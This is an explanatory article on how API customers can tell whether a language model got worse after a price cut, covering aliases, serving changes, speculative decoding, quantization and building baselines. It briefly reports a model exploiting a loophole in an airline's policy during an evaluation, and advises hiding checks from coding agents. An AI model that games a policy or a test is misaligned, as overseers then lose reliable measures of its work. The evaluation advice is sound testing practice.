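# How to tell whether a language model got worse after its price was cut

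## What can change when a model's price falls

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question or an instruction, it writes an answer. The strongest models run in data centres, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek sell access to them over the internet. Prices have been falling fast. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut the prices of several popular models, in one case by 80 percent. A customer who sees such a large discount may well wonder whether the model is still the same one, or still as good.

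A provider (the company that runs the model and sells access to it) can change several parts of the service without changing the model's name, so "the model" may not refer to the same thing before and after a price cut. The provider can also cut the price and change nothing else.

### What the buyer pays for and sees

Developers buy access through an API, which lets their software send a prompt and receive an answer. The provider bills by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Price lists give several rates in dollars per million tokens. Output tokens, which the model writes, usually cost several times more than input tokens, which the customer sends. The provider charges less for cached input, which is text it has already processed for an earlier request and kept. OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's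 rate and adding up the results.

GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. A coding agent (a model that works through a programming task in many steps, using tools) might resend 100,000 cached tokens of conversation, add 2,000 new ones and get 1,000 back. The cached tokens would cost 10 cents, the new input 2 cents and the output 5 cents, so cached tokens would make up 97 percent of the traffic and 59 percent of the bill.

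The headline percentage of a price cut may apply to only one rate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it kept Fable 5's input and output prices and cut the price of cached input by 75 percent. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the blogger Woolf (2026) estimates that this made the model 70 to 75 percent cheaper to use for coding, reasoning that cache reads account for 96 to 99 percent of an agent's token spending. In the example above, with the same input and output prices, the saving would be 44 percent. Both figures are possible, because the saving depends on how long the conversation runs and how much the model writes.

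A buyer sees only the name of the model they requested and the answer it returns. The weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay on the provider's machines, and only the provider knows how those machines run it. Outsiders can examine GPT-6 Astra even less than many other models. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that customers cannot set its temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or obtain logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Both would help anyone trying to detect a change. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since anyone may download the weights and run a reference copy, though this can take powerful hardware. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) puts the practical minimum for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at a server with eight GPUs, the processors that run such models.

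### Three kinds of price cut

Sometimes a provider lowers the price of a model it already sells. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna to API customers on 9 July 2026 and repriced it on 30 July. Input fell from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens and output from $6 to $1.20, according to the developer forum thread *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*. OpenAI told Axios that it had made the systems that serve the model more efficient (*OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*). It had likewise cut the price of the older model o3 in June 2025. The customer's code keeps calling the same model name, so the customer needs to find out whether the changes that reduced the provider's costs also altered the answers. If they did and the provider didn't disclose it, the customer will need results from before the cut to demonstrate this silent change.

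In other cases the provider releases a new version and charges less for it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 at $4 for input and $20 for output, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5, and explained that the new model takes less computing power to serve. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol the same day at half the discounted price of its predecessor. The old model is unchanged in these cases. Customers can choose whether to switch and, while both models are on sale, can test them on the same tasks. If the new model isn't good enough for their work, that is not evidence that the provider degraded a model.

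A provider may keep accepting an old model name but send the requests to a cheaper model. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing all requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`, which it had launched in July at a lower price and with less wordy output. In September, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had announced that requests for its retired V4-Flash would temporarily go to the newer V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). After such a switch, the customer's program keeps working and its logs still show the old name. Both companies announced the change, but a customer who missed the notice could not tell it from an unannounced one. Anyone assessing the change needs to establish whether the replacement does the job as well and whether the people relying on it know they have been moved. Comparing the two models side by side may no longer be possible, because the provider has stopped serving the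 old one.

### Four layers under one name

When most people say that a model has changed, they mean its weights. A model with new weights is a different model, even if it keeps the same name. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI switched the name `gpt-realtime-mini`, which it uses for a voice model, to a version from December 2025. It told customers which dated name to use if they wanted the October version back.

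The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the model's weights. It routes requests to machines, batches many customers' requests together and sets the numerical precision of the arithmetic. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster in February 2026 by working on this layer, and stated that the weights had not changed. Faults around the model can also reduce quality. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna went on sale on 22 September 2026 with a bug in image encoding, the step that prepares a picture for the model, which made them worse at understanding images. OpenAI fixed the bug three days later without changing the models' names, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Any baseline (results kept for later comparison) recorded on image tasks during those three days was affected by the bug.

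Settings can also change. The most important is reasoning effort, which controls how many tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The default was medium in GPT-5 but none in GPT-5.1, which followed in November 2025. A developer who had never set it and changed only the model name therefore went from a model that reasoned first to one that did not. Settings can also fail to take effect. Until January 2026, the image model `gpt-image-1.5` applied high fidelity to edits even when the customer had specified low fidelity, which was the default. When OpenAI fixed this, some customers may have seen their pictures get worse because the model had begun applying the low-fidelity setting correctly.

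The outermost layer is the harness, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own), the tools and the handling of memory. API customers often write their own harness, and then any change to it is theirs. In a finished product such as ChatGPT, the provider writes it. OpenAI also offers a ready-made harness through its Agents API. On 30 October 2026 it changed how that harness condenses long conversations and warned that token use might rise. A complaint about a chat app is therefore of little use to an API customer, because the app and the customer's own product may share almost nothing except the model's weights.

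A provider can truthfully report that a model's weights are unchanged even if the serving stack, the default settings and the harness have all changed.

### Aliases, snapshots and what providers promise

A model name can be an alias, which the provider may point at a new version, or a snapshot, which is meant to stay fixed. For instance, `gpt-5.6` is an alias that points to `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page. Snapshot names traditionally included a date, but providers have been dropping it, so customers can no longer tell from the name alone whether it is an alias or a snapshot.

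Anthropic makes the most explicit promise. In *Model IDs and versioning*, it commits to keeping the weights and configuration of an existing model ID unchanged and giving any updated version a new ID. This includes dateless names such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which are snapshots from the 4.6 generation onwards. The older short name `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version, and customers can check which version an alias points to with the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers (filters that screen for harmful content) or the sampling logic, which picks each next token. Anthropic says these may change and occasionally make a small difference to the answers. If a stable model starts behaving differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

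OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version of a model so that its performance and behaviour stay consistent. It lists only one for GPT-6 Astra, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. By contrast, `chat-latest` follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI moved it to a different model in August, October and November 2026. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, said that the company never silently changes models in the API and would give a changed model a new name, except in the case of a `latest`-type alias (quoted in Willison, 2025).

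Google promises less, saying only that its stable models "usually don't change", according to its guide to model names. Aliases ending in `latest` switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. The guide's example of a stable name was `gemini-3.5-flash`, which Google redirected in October. On Google's cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically fails with an error instead, according to Google. The error is inconvenient, but it makes clear to customers that their request wasn't answered.

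DeepSeek uses model names more like product-line names, so the model behind a name can change. When DeepSeek (2026) released the official V4-Pro in August, it told customers that model names would stay the same. In October it released an updated version of V4.1-Flash under the existing name and at the existing price, as Yotta Labs reported.

Buyers cannot inspect the model to check the seller's statements, but the statements are useful for deciding what would count as a breach. Anthropic would breach its commitment if it served different weights under `claude-sonnet-4-6`, whereas OpenAI has said that the model behind `chat-latest` will change.

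### What counts as a regression

A regression is a lasting fall in quality on the same tasks, measured in the same way. Each part of that definition excludes something people regularly report as a model getting worse. "Lasting" excludes a bad afternoon during an outage, and "the same tasks" excludes failures on harder work than the model received last month.

A model's behaviour can change without its quality falling. Google presented the shorter answers of Gemini 3.6 Flash as an improvement that developers had asked for. Shorter answers might break a customer's software if it expects long ones, but they could be just as correct as before. Whether the difference counts as a loss depends on what the customer needs, so a tester has to define quality before looking at the results.

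Task drift is a change in the tasks sent to the model, or in how they are graded, that affects the score while the model stays the same. For example, the success rate of a company's support bot can drop when customers start asking about a new product that none of its documents cover, even though the provider has changed nothing.

### Why suspicion is reasonable and timing proves little

Only the seller knows which weights are running, at what precision and with what settings, and it saves money if it can serve something cheaper without buyers noticing. That is reason enough to test, even for buyers who trust the seller, but it is not evidence that the model got worse.

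The date of a price cut doesn't show that the model changed, since providers have many reasons to charge less that require no change to the model. Woolf interprets the cuts of summer 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic reacting to each other, and Axios points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Some cuts are marketing. OpenAI described its August discount on GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional and guaranteed it only until 21 November. Anthropic announced on 10 August that Claude Sonnet 5 would keep its introductory price, which didn't change anyone's current bill.

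Models and serving systems change throughout the year, so almost any price cut will fall close to some other change. On the day OpenAI cut the price of Luna, it also introduced a faster processing mode for the same model family. Changes also happen without price cuts, so checking only after a cut would miss some of them. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) reported that DeepSeek raised prices by up to 1,100 percent when it released the official V4-Pro.

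Customers also examine a model more closely after a price cut. In *OpenAI dropped price of o3*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from the day of that cut in June 2025, one user noticed that o3's published rating on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, had fallen from 2706 to 2517. The user suspected that OpenAI had substituted a weaker model. Another user then found in a footnote that OpenAI had switched to a harder set of problems.

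## How providers save money, and which savings can lower quality

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the provider's GPUs run a forward pass, in which they read the model's weights from memory and calculate the probability of each possible next token. The serving software then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. A provider can save money by making each pass cheaper, running fewer passes or leaving less hardware idle. Some of these savings change the probabilities by more than rounding, which can make the model worse.

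### Savings that should leave the answers alone

Load balancing means sending each request to a machine that has room for it. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), an engineering account from the day before the Luna price cut, describes choosing machines by location, spare capacity, chip type, prompt length and whether the machine has already cached part of the prompt. Better routing leaves fewer GPUs idle without changing the model's calculation.

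Providers also rewrite their kernels, the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the GPU. A faster kernel might move less data while still computing the same formula. Batching lets the GPU read the weights once and use them for many customers' requests at the same time.

Prompt caching avoids repeating work. The model calculates intermediate results for each token in a prompt, and the provider can store them in a key-value (KV) cache. Each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the next request starts with exactly the same text, the model can reuse the stored results instead of calculating identical ones again. A change near the beginning makes the stored results after it unusable, so OpenAI's harness adds new material only at the end of a conversation.

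These changes can affect an answer only because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. A different kernel, chip or batch size can therefore shift the probabilities slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one is selected, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same questions. They tested two Cloudflare models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters (weights), that pick an option from a fixed list instead of writing text. On 2,400 questions, raising the batch size from 1 to 8 changed 8 of the smaller model's answers and 15 of the larger one's. Switching one kernel changed 10 and 14, respectively. Restarting a server with identical settings changed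 between 0 and 22 answers, depending on the software and the numerical precision. Average accuracy hardly changed. On the full set of 31,275 questions, switching serving software at the original precision lowered it by at most 0.02 percentage points.

Longer outputs have more chances to diverge. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite an experiment by Patodiya (2026) in which reusing cached text made 37.4 percent of an agent's repeated runs diverge at 16-bit precision. Without reuse, every run repeated exactly. A divergent run may still reach an equally good result.

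### Speculative decoding

The exact version of speculative decoding does not lower quality, even though a smaller and weaker model writes much of the text. This draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model that the customer is paying for, known as the target, checks them all in a single forward pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) proves that the exact version leaves the target's output distribution unchanged, so every possible answer is as probable as it would be if the target had written it alone.

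The proof depends on how the software decides which tokens to keep. Here *p* is the target model's probability for a token, and *q* is the draft model's probability for the same token.

1. The draft model picks a token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The target calculates its probabilities for the same position.
3. The software keeps the proposed token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). It therefore always keeps a token to which the target gives at least as high a probability as the draft model does, and sometimes rejects one that the draft model overrates.
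4. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrates. It calculates max(0, *p* − *q*) for each token and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no". The target gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. In 1,000 attempts, the draft model proposes "yes" about 800 times and "no" about 200 times. The software keeps each "yes" with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so it keeps about 600 and rejects about 200. It keeps every "no", because the target gives "no" a higher probability than the draft model does. "No" is also the only word for which *p* − *q* is above zero, so it replaces every rejected "yes". The final output has about 600 "yes" and 400 "no", as it would if the target had chosen the words itself.

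The same calculation works for any number of possible tokens. The probability that the draft model proposes a given token and the software keeps it is *q* × min(1, *p*/*q*), which equals the smaller of *p* and *q*. Where that falls short of *p*, the replacements make up exactly the difference, because the probability of a rejection equals the sum of all the shortfalls. When the draft model proposes several tokens, the software checks them in order and discards everything after the first rejection.

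A bad draft model wastes computing but can't harm the answer. With a good one, if the software keeps each proposed token 80 percent of the time and the draft model proposes five at once, each pass of the target produces an average of 3.7 tokens instead of the usual one, according to the formula from Leviathan and colleagues. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, used the method to make the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2 to 2.5 times faster. They qualified the guarantee with the words "within hardware numerics", meaning that rounding can still cause small differences. *Speculative Decoding*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source serving engine vLLM, gives the same warning and adds that batch size can also cause differences.

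### Approximate versions and bugs

The guarantee holds only if the software follows the rule exactly. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), a widely used shortcut is to draw the replacement from the target's ordinary probabilities instead of from the shortfalls. In the example above, the 200 replacements would then split into 120 "yes" and 80 "no", so the software would output "yes" 72 percent of the time instead of the target's 60 percent.

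Other versions deliberately accept more of the draft model's tokens. Leviathan and colleagues describe a "lenience" setting that divides *q* by a chosen factor before the comparison. With a factor of 2, the software in the example would accept every token, so customers would get "yes" 80 percent of the time, just as they would from the draft model alone. On a translation task, a factor of 10 raised the calculated speed-up from 2.5 times to 5 times.

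In *Margins, Not Windows*, Urbán, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a trade lowers accuracy. Their software keeps a mismatched token if the target model gives it at least a fifth of the probability of the most likely token. Together with a more flexible way of drafting, this raised throughput by up to 56 percent over a strong exact method on three models of about 8 billion parameters. On average, the models kept 94 to 96 percent of their accuracy on mathematics and coding tasks. At that rate, a score of 80 would fall to between 75 and 77.

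Bugs can also break the guarantee. In *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right*, Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested two public research programs that combine speculative decoding with batching. Such programs keep a different number of tokens for each request in a batch, and these two lost track of which cached results belonged to which position. Given the opening "The weather today is", one wrote "not" over and over, which anyone would notice. But the other also took some tokens from the draft model that should have come from the target, and that error alone could produce fluent text of slightly lower quality. The team's corrected software matched ordinary decoding in 95 percent of cases, and they attributed the other mismatches to rounding.

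OpenAI uses speculative decoding for GPT-5.6 and says one aim of its serving work is to preserve the model's intelligence. It doesn't publish its rule for accepting drafted tokens, so outsiders can't confirm that its version leaves the model's output distribution unchanged.

### Lower numerical precision

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format, and a provider can round them to 8 or 4 bits. In the builds that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested, the 27-billion-parameter model shrank from 54 gigabytes at 16 bits to 29 at 8 bits and 17 at 4. The GPU then has less to read for every token and more memory for other customers' requests. Providers can also quantize the KV cache. According to *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly doubles the number of requests a GPU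 can handle at once.

Unlike a faster kernel, quantization changes the numbers used in the calculation. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects performance in more than 800 evaluations. After subtracting the score that guessing would earn, they calculated what share of the original model's performance each quantized model kept. The table gives their results for three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, all quantized with a common method called GPTQ.

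| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.1% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 8.4% |

Quantizing to 8 bits caused no measurable loss in these tests, while quantizing to 2 bits made the model unusable. In between, the loss depends heavily on the method and also on the type of task. At 3 bits, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 kept 38 percent of its performance when Zhou and colleagues simply rounded each weight, but 91 percent with the best method they tried. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the same model kept about 90 percent of its performance on commonsense questions and 77 percent on knowledge and reasoning.

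Published results differ on whether 4-bit precision lowers quality noticeably. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) found a noticeable drop in quality at 4 bits for most methods on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and warned that even an 8-bit KV cache is "not risk-free". Retraining the model for the lower precision recovers some of the lost quality, but not all of it. In *QUASAR* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 67.6 points over nine benchmarks with the better of two retraining methods, compared with 68.6 at full precision. Its score for following instructions fell further, from 84.8 to 81.2.

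An average over easy benchmarks can hide a loss on hard ones. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) simply rounded the weights of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to 4 bits. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 94 to 91, but its score on the AIME competition problems fell from 76.7 to 50. AIME has only 30 problems, and the model lost eight of them. Two 4-bit methods that were more careful scored 80, one problem more than the original. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in failed attempts to quantize the Laguna coding models. The damage appeared mostly on coding tasks that an agent works through in many steps, and much less on benchmarks with a single question and answer.

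Lian and colleagues also found that rounding can lengthen a model's reasoning without lowering its accuracy. A 30-billion-parameter reasoning model rounded to 4 bits scored 75.6 on the reasoning tasks, against 74.8 at full precision, but its reasoning was 43 percent longer on average. More careful rounding methods added between 4 and 14 percent. A customer who pays for reasoning tokens would therefore pay more per task at the same token price, which could offset part of a price cut.

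These experiments used open-weight models far smaller than the largest commercial ones. Larger models often tolerate quantization better. Zhou and colleagues cite results for Llama 3.1 at 3 bits, where the 8-billion-parameter version's score fell from 73.7 to 59.2 and the 70-billion version's only from 79.0 to 77.0. But in one 4-bit format, Cloudflare's 27-billion-parameter model changed slightly more of its answers than the 9-billion one did. The published figures show which losses are plausible, but not how a particular provider's quantization has affected a particular model.

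### Flips

In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, a 27-billion-parameter model answered only six fewer of 31,275 questions correctly in one 4-bit format than at 16 bits. But quantization changed 1,000 answers, of which 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues tested six quantization schemes. Throughout their tests they found "flips", which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped.

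Quantization corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils, even though random damage should do more harm than good when a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain that quantization shifts all the probabilities slightly, which changes an answer only if the top two options were nearly tied. Near-ties are more common among the questions the model gets wrong, so wrong answers change more often than right ones.

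Dutta and colleagues found that quantizing a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 4 bits changed 3.7 percent of its right answers and 9.5 percent of its wrong ones. If the model originally got 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right, it would lose about 22 right answers and change about 38 wrong ones. If a third of those 38 changed to the correct option, it would gain about 13. Accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, although about 35 answers would have switched between right and wrong. They also found that the share changing to the correct option is usually somewhat higher than a third, so the gains and losses are even closer.

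Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone may be enough if the customer's work closely resembles the benchmark. But they mainly argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, and that flips, answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right, show how far it is from being one. They also had GPT-4 grade the models' written conversations, and models with many flips did significantly worse even though their benchmark scores had stayed steady. A customer who has checked a model's answers one by one, or built software around them, can suffer from 436 new errors and benefit little from 430 corrections elsewhere.

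Counting flips also detects quantization more easily than comparing accuracy does. On Blagojevich and Sunderland's 2,400 questions, the 4-bit versions changed between 84 and 139 answers, while restarts and other technical causes changed at most 22. The 8-bit versions changed between 21 and 51, and the low end of that range is indistinguishable from the effect of a restart.

### Smaller models, less reasoning and shorter context

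Replacing the model with a smaller one saves more than almost anything else. The replacement may be a distilled model, which a developer has trained to imitate a larger one's outputs. Cloudflare's two models give some idea of how much quality a smaller model loses, though neither is presented as a copy of the other. The 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 18 gigabytes at full precision. The 27-billion-parameter model takes up slightly less in a 4-bit format, and was still about 1.5 percentage points more accurate. A provider short of memory could therefore lose less quality by quantizing a large model than by replacing it with a small one. The provider could also remove some of the model's layers, but Dutta and colleagues found that flips rose steadily with every layer removed, even while accuracy held.

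Routing uses the cheap model only for some requests. In one version, the cheap model answers first, and the software sends the question to the expensive model if the cheap one's top answer has a low probability. Blagojevich and Sunderland tried this with a quantized model answering first and the original as the backup. On public benchmarks, the combined system agreed with the original on 99.5 to 99.7 percent of questions when it sent 17 to 18 percent of them to the original. On their own business data, they had to send 26 to 30 percent. A provider that tunes its router on benchmarks could therefore send too many of a customer's requests to the cheap model.

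A provider can also make a model reason less before it answers. This saves the most money where customers pay a flat subscription. An API provider that bills reasoning as output has less to gain, because it loses revenue as its costs fall. A model that uses fewer reasoning tokens may just be more efficient, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task. But a model that reasons less can also stop before it has found a mistake.

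Shortening the context also has mixed effects. OpenAI's harness for its coding agent Codex and for ChatGPT Work cuts off any tool's output at 10,000 tokens unless the model requests a different limit, and loads some tool descriptions only when the model needs them. OpenAI argues that an overfull context distracts the model. If so, trimming it can improve the answers. But if the error message explaining a crash comes after the 10,000th token, the model won't receive it unless it requests more output.

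### The engineering behind the Luna price cut

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presented Luna's 80 percent price cut as passing on the savings the company had described the day before. OpenAI gave figures for two of them. New kernels, many written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's largest model, cut serving costs by 20 percent. Hundreds of experiments that Sol ran on its own draft model raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent.

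If the two savings multiply, the cost falls to 0.8/1.15 = 0.70 of what it was, a reduction of about 30 percent. For cost to fall as far as the price, other savings would have to remove 71 percent of the remaining cost. Even the 30 percent may not apply to Luna, since the draft model was Sol's and OpenAI gave no serving cost for Luna. OpenAI also didn't say when the savings began, and the launch price could already have included any that were in place when Luna launched.

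OpenAI credits several other improvements without giving figures for them. It says load balancing alone "dramatically reduced" its costs. It also tuned batching, the KV cache and the division of work between chips to suit different kinds of requests. Together, these changes could plausibly save a lot. The improvements to the harness and the model's more direct way of working are weaker explanations for the 80 percent cut in the price per token, because they mainly reduce the number of tokens a task needs.

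OpenAI's other prices are a further reason not to treat the size of Luna's price cut as a measure of engineering savings. On the same day, OpenAI lowered the price of the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent and left Sol's price unchanged, although the improvement to the draft model was made for Sol. Luna may have had additional savings. OpenAI may also have had more room, or more reason, to lower Luna's price.

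How far OpenAI could cut the price without losing money depends on its profit margin, which it doesn't publish for individual models. If a million input tokens, which sold for $1 at launch, cost 25 cents to process, a 30 percent saving would bring the cost down to 17.5 cents, and OpenAI could charge the new price of 20 cents and still make a small profit. If the original cost was 60 cents, it would fall to 42, and OpenAI would lose 22 cents on every million tokens. Companies sometimes accept such losses to win customers, so the model wouldn't have to get worse in either case.

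OpenAI faced plenty of competitive pressure to cut prices. In June, weeks before the engineering account, Tech Brew's *How low can tokens go?* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering a large price cut to get ahead of Anthropic. Axios noted that such cuts often come months after a launch, whereas Luna's came after three weeks. DeepSeek was selling V4 Pro for $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have compared poorly with V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. The cut led the programmer Willison (2026) to move a demonstration site from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna the same day.

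Prices kept falling after that. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, and again credited better inference (running the model) and caching (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

None of this rules out a change that lowered Luna's quality. In its two July posts, OpenAI doesn't mention quantization or say that Luna's weights or precision stayed the same. Its promise of "no change in intelligence" referred to the new fast mode for Sol. Sanders's general assurance that OpenAI never silently changes API models would cover a swap of Luna's weights, but it might not cover a lower precision in the serving stack.

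## Choosing what to measure and recording a baseline

To show that a model changed unannounced, a customer needs results from before the change. There may be little time to collect them. Luna's price, for example, was cut three weeks after launch. The safest time to record a baseline is when the customer first starts using the model.

### What to log on every call

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) argues that an API customer buys a dated contract, not just a model name. The contract includes the model requested, the model served, the settings, the prompt and the price on that day. A change in any of these between two runs could explain a difference in scores.

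| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | The provider may redirect an old name to another model |
| Any build identifier | It can reveal a change behind an unchanged name |
| Provider, region and service tier | Different machines may run the same weights differently |
| Every setting, including those left unset | Defaults differ between models and can change |
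| Full prompt, with system prompt and tool descriptions | A small edit can move the score |
| Complete raw answer and the reason it ended | The tester can grade it again, and can tell a wrong answer from a refusal or a cut-off |
| Input, cached, reasoning and visible output tokens | They determine the cost |
| Time to first token and total time | A change in speed may point to a change in the serving stack |
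| Date, time and current prices | They place the result before or after the cut |

The API returns most of this information with each answer. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, each response includes the model name, the time, the reason the answer ended and separate counts of cached and reasoning tokens. It can also include the service tier, which may differ from the one the customer requested. Anthropic also returns a region and, after a refusal, a category such as "cyber". Build identifiers are harder to get. OpenAI (2023) described its `system_fingerprint` field as identifying the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration behind an answer, but has since deprecated it. Anthropic's example response has no equivalent field.

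OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for software logs, has separate fields for the model requested and the model returned. It also warns that prompts and answers are likely to contain personal data, so a customer who logs real traffic has to remove that data or restrict who can read it.

Leaving a setting out of a request can cause trouble even when its default is documented. Moon sent 30 problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition to Claude Sonnet 5, five times each with reasoning effort set to high and five times each with the setting left out. High is the documented default, so the two requests should have been equivalent. The model got 139 of 150 answers right with the explicit setting and 137 without it, but the calls with the explicit setting cost 15 percent more on average. Moon always queued those calls first, so the order may explain the difference in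 cost. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by specifying every setting from the start.

### Why the raw answers matter

If the grader turns out to be wrong, the tester can correct the stored scores only by regrading the model's saved responses. Moon saved each response before extracting the final answer from it, so that a crash in the extraction software couldn't count as a failure by the model.

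In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with published ones, question by question. On one benchmark, the published answers from the open model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced answers, some of them correct. Someone who saw only the average scores would have concluded that the model was slightly weaker in the published run, not that it had returned no answers.

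Sometimes the grading rule needs to change. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had expected. A tester who decides that such answers deserve credit can apply the new rule to both old and new answers.

Saving the raw answers also helps when another language model grades them, since the grader's provider may change it too. The tester can then mix the old and new answers, hide their dates and have the current grader mark them all.

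### Building the panel

The panel (the fixed set of tasks that the tester will run repeatedly) should come mainly from the customer's own work. As hamel.dev's *AI Evals* points out, a high score on a public science or coding benchmark gives little information about a product whose tasks the benchmark doesn't include.

Models may also have seen public questions in training. In Moon's preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort solved two problems from the 2025 AIME using about 10 output tokens each, too few to include any reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. Moon treats this as a sign, but not proof, that the model had memorised the older answers. A model that has memorised an answer may keep giving it even after its reasoning gets worse. At least some of the panel's questions should therefore stay unpublished, although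 the provider will still receive them.

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker or support queue. That is enough to detect large changes, but detecting smaller losses takes more tasks. Two experts should independently agree on whether an answer passes, and each task should have a known solution that the grader accepts. If a strong model never solves a task in many attempts, the task is probably broken. For coding agents, Anthropic recommends starting every run from the same saved version of the code and deleting the checks from the agent's copy so the agent can't find them.

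Anthropic also recommends that regression tests have a pass rate of nearly 100 percent. Such tests are good at revealing outright failures but can miss a slight decline. If a change cut the odds of a right answer by a quarter on every question, the model's success rate would fall from 50 to 43 percent on a harder question but only from 98 to 97 percent on an easy one. A panel meant to detect subtle losses should therefore consist mostly of questions the model sometimes gets wrong, with a few easy ones to catch outright failures.

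Once the panel is ready, the tester freezes the prompts, the tools, the grader and the software that runs the tests. If a language model does the grading, the tester should call it by a snapshot name rather than an alias.

### Why the baseline needs fresh runs

Choosing questions that the model sometimes gets wrong leads to regression to the mean. Some questions will look difficult only because the model got them wrong by chance when the tester tried them, and they will look easier on the next run even if nothing has changed.

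Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate questions. 800 are easy, and the model gets them right 90 percent of the time. The other 200 are harder, and it gets them right half the time. The tester tries each question four times and builds a panel from those with exactly two right answers. About 75 of the harder questions pass this filter, but so do about 39 of the easy ones, by bad luck. The panel's score in the selection run is exactly 50 percent, because every question in it was answered correctly two times out of four. In fresh runs the model gets the easy questions right 90 percent of the time again, and the panel's score rises to about 64 percent.

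If the model then gets worse and its score falls from 64 to 55, a tester who used the selection run as the baseline will report a 5-point improvement. The error can also go the other way. If the model got those 800 questions right only 10 percent of the time, it would score about 36 on the panel in fresh runs, and the tester would wrongly report a 14-point loss.

To keep selection bias out of the baseline, the tester can discard the scores from the run used to choose the questions and run the finished panel again. Spreading these new runs over several days lets the baseline include ordinary variation in the service. Detecting a smaller loss takes more runs. Tasks drawn from past failures also need fresh runs, since the customer noticed them because the model had failed.

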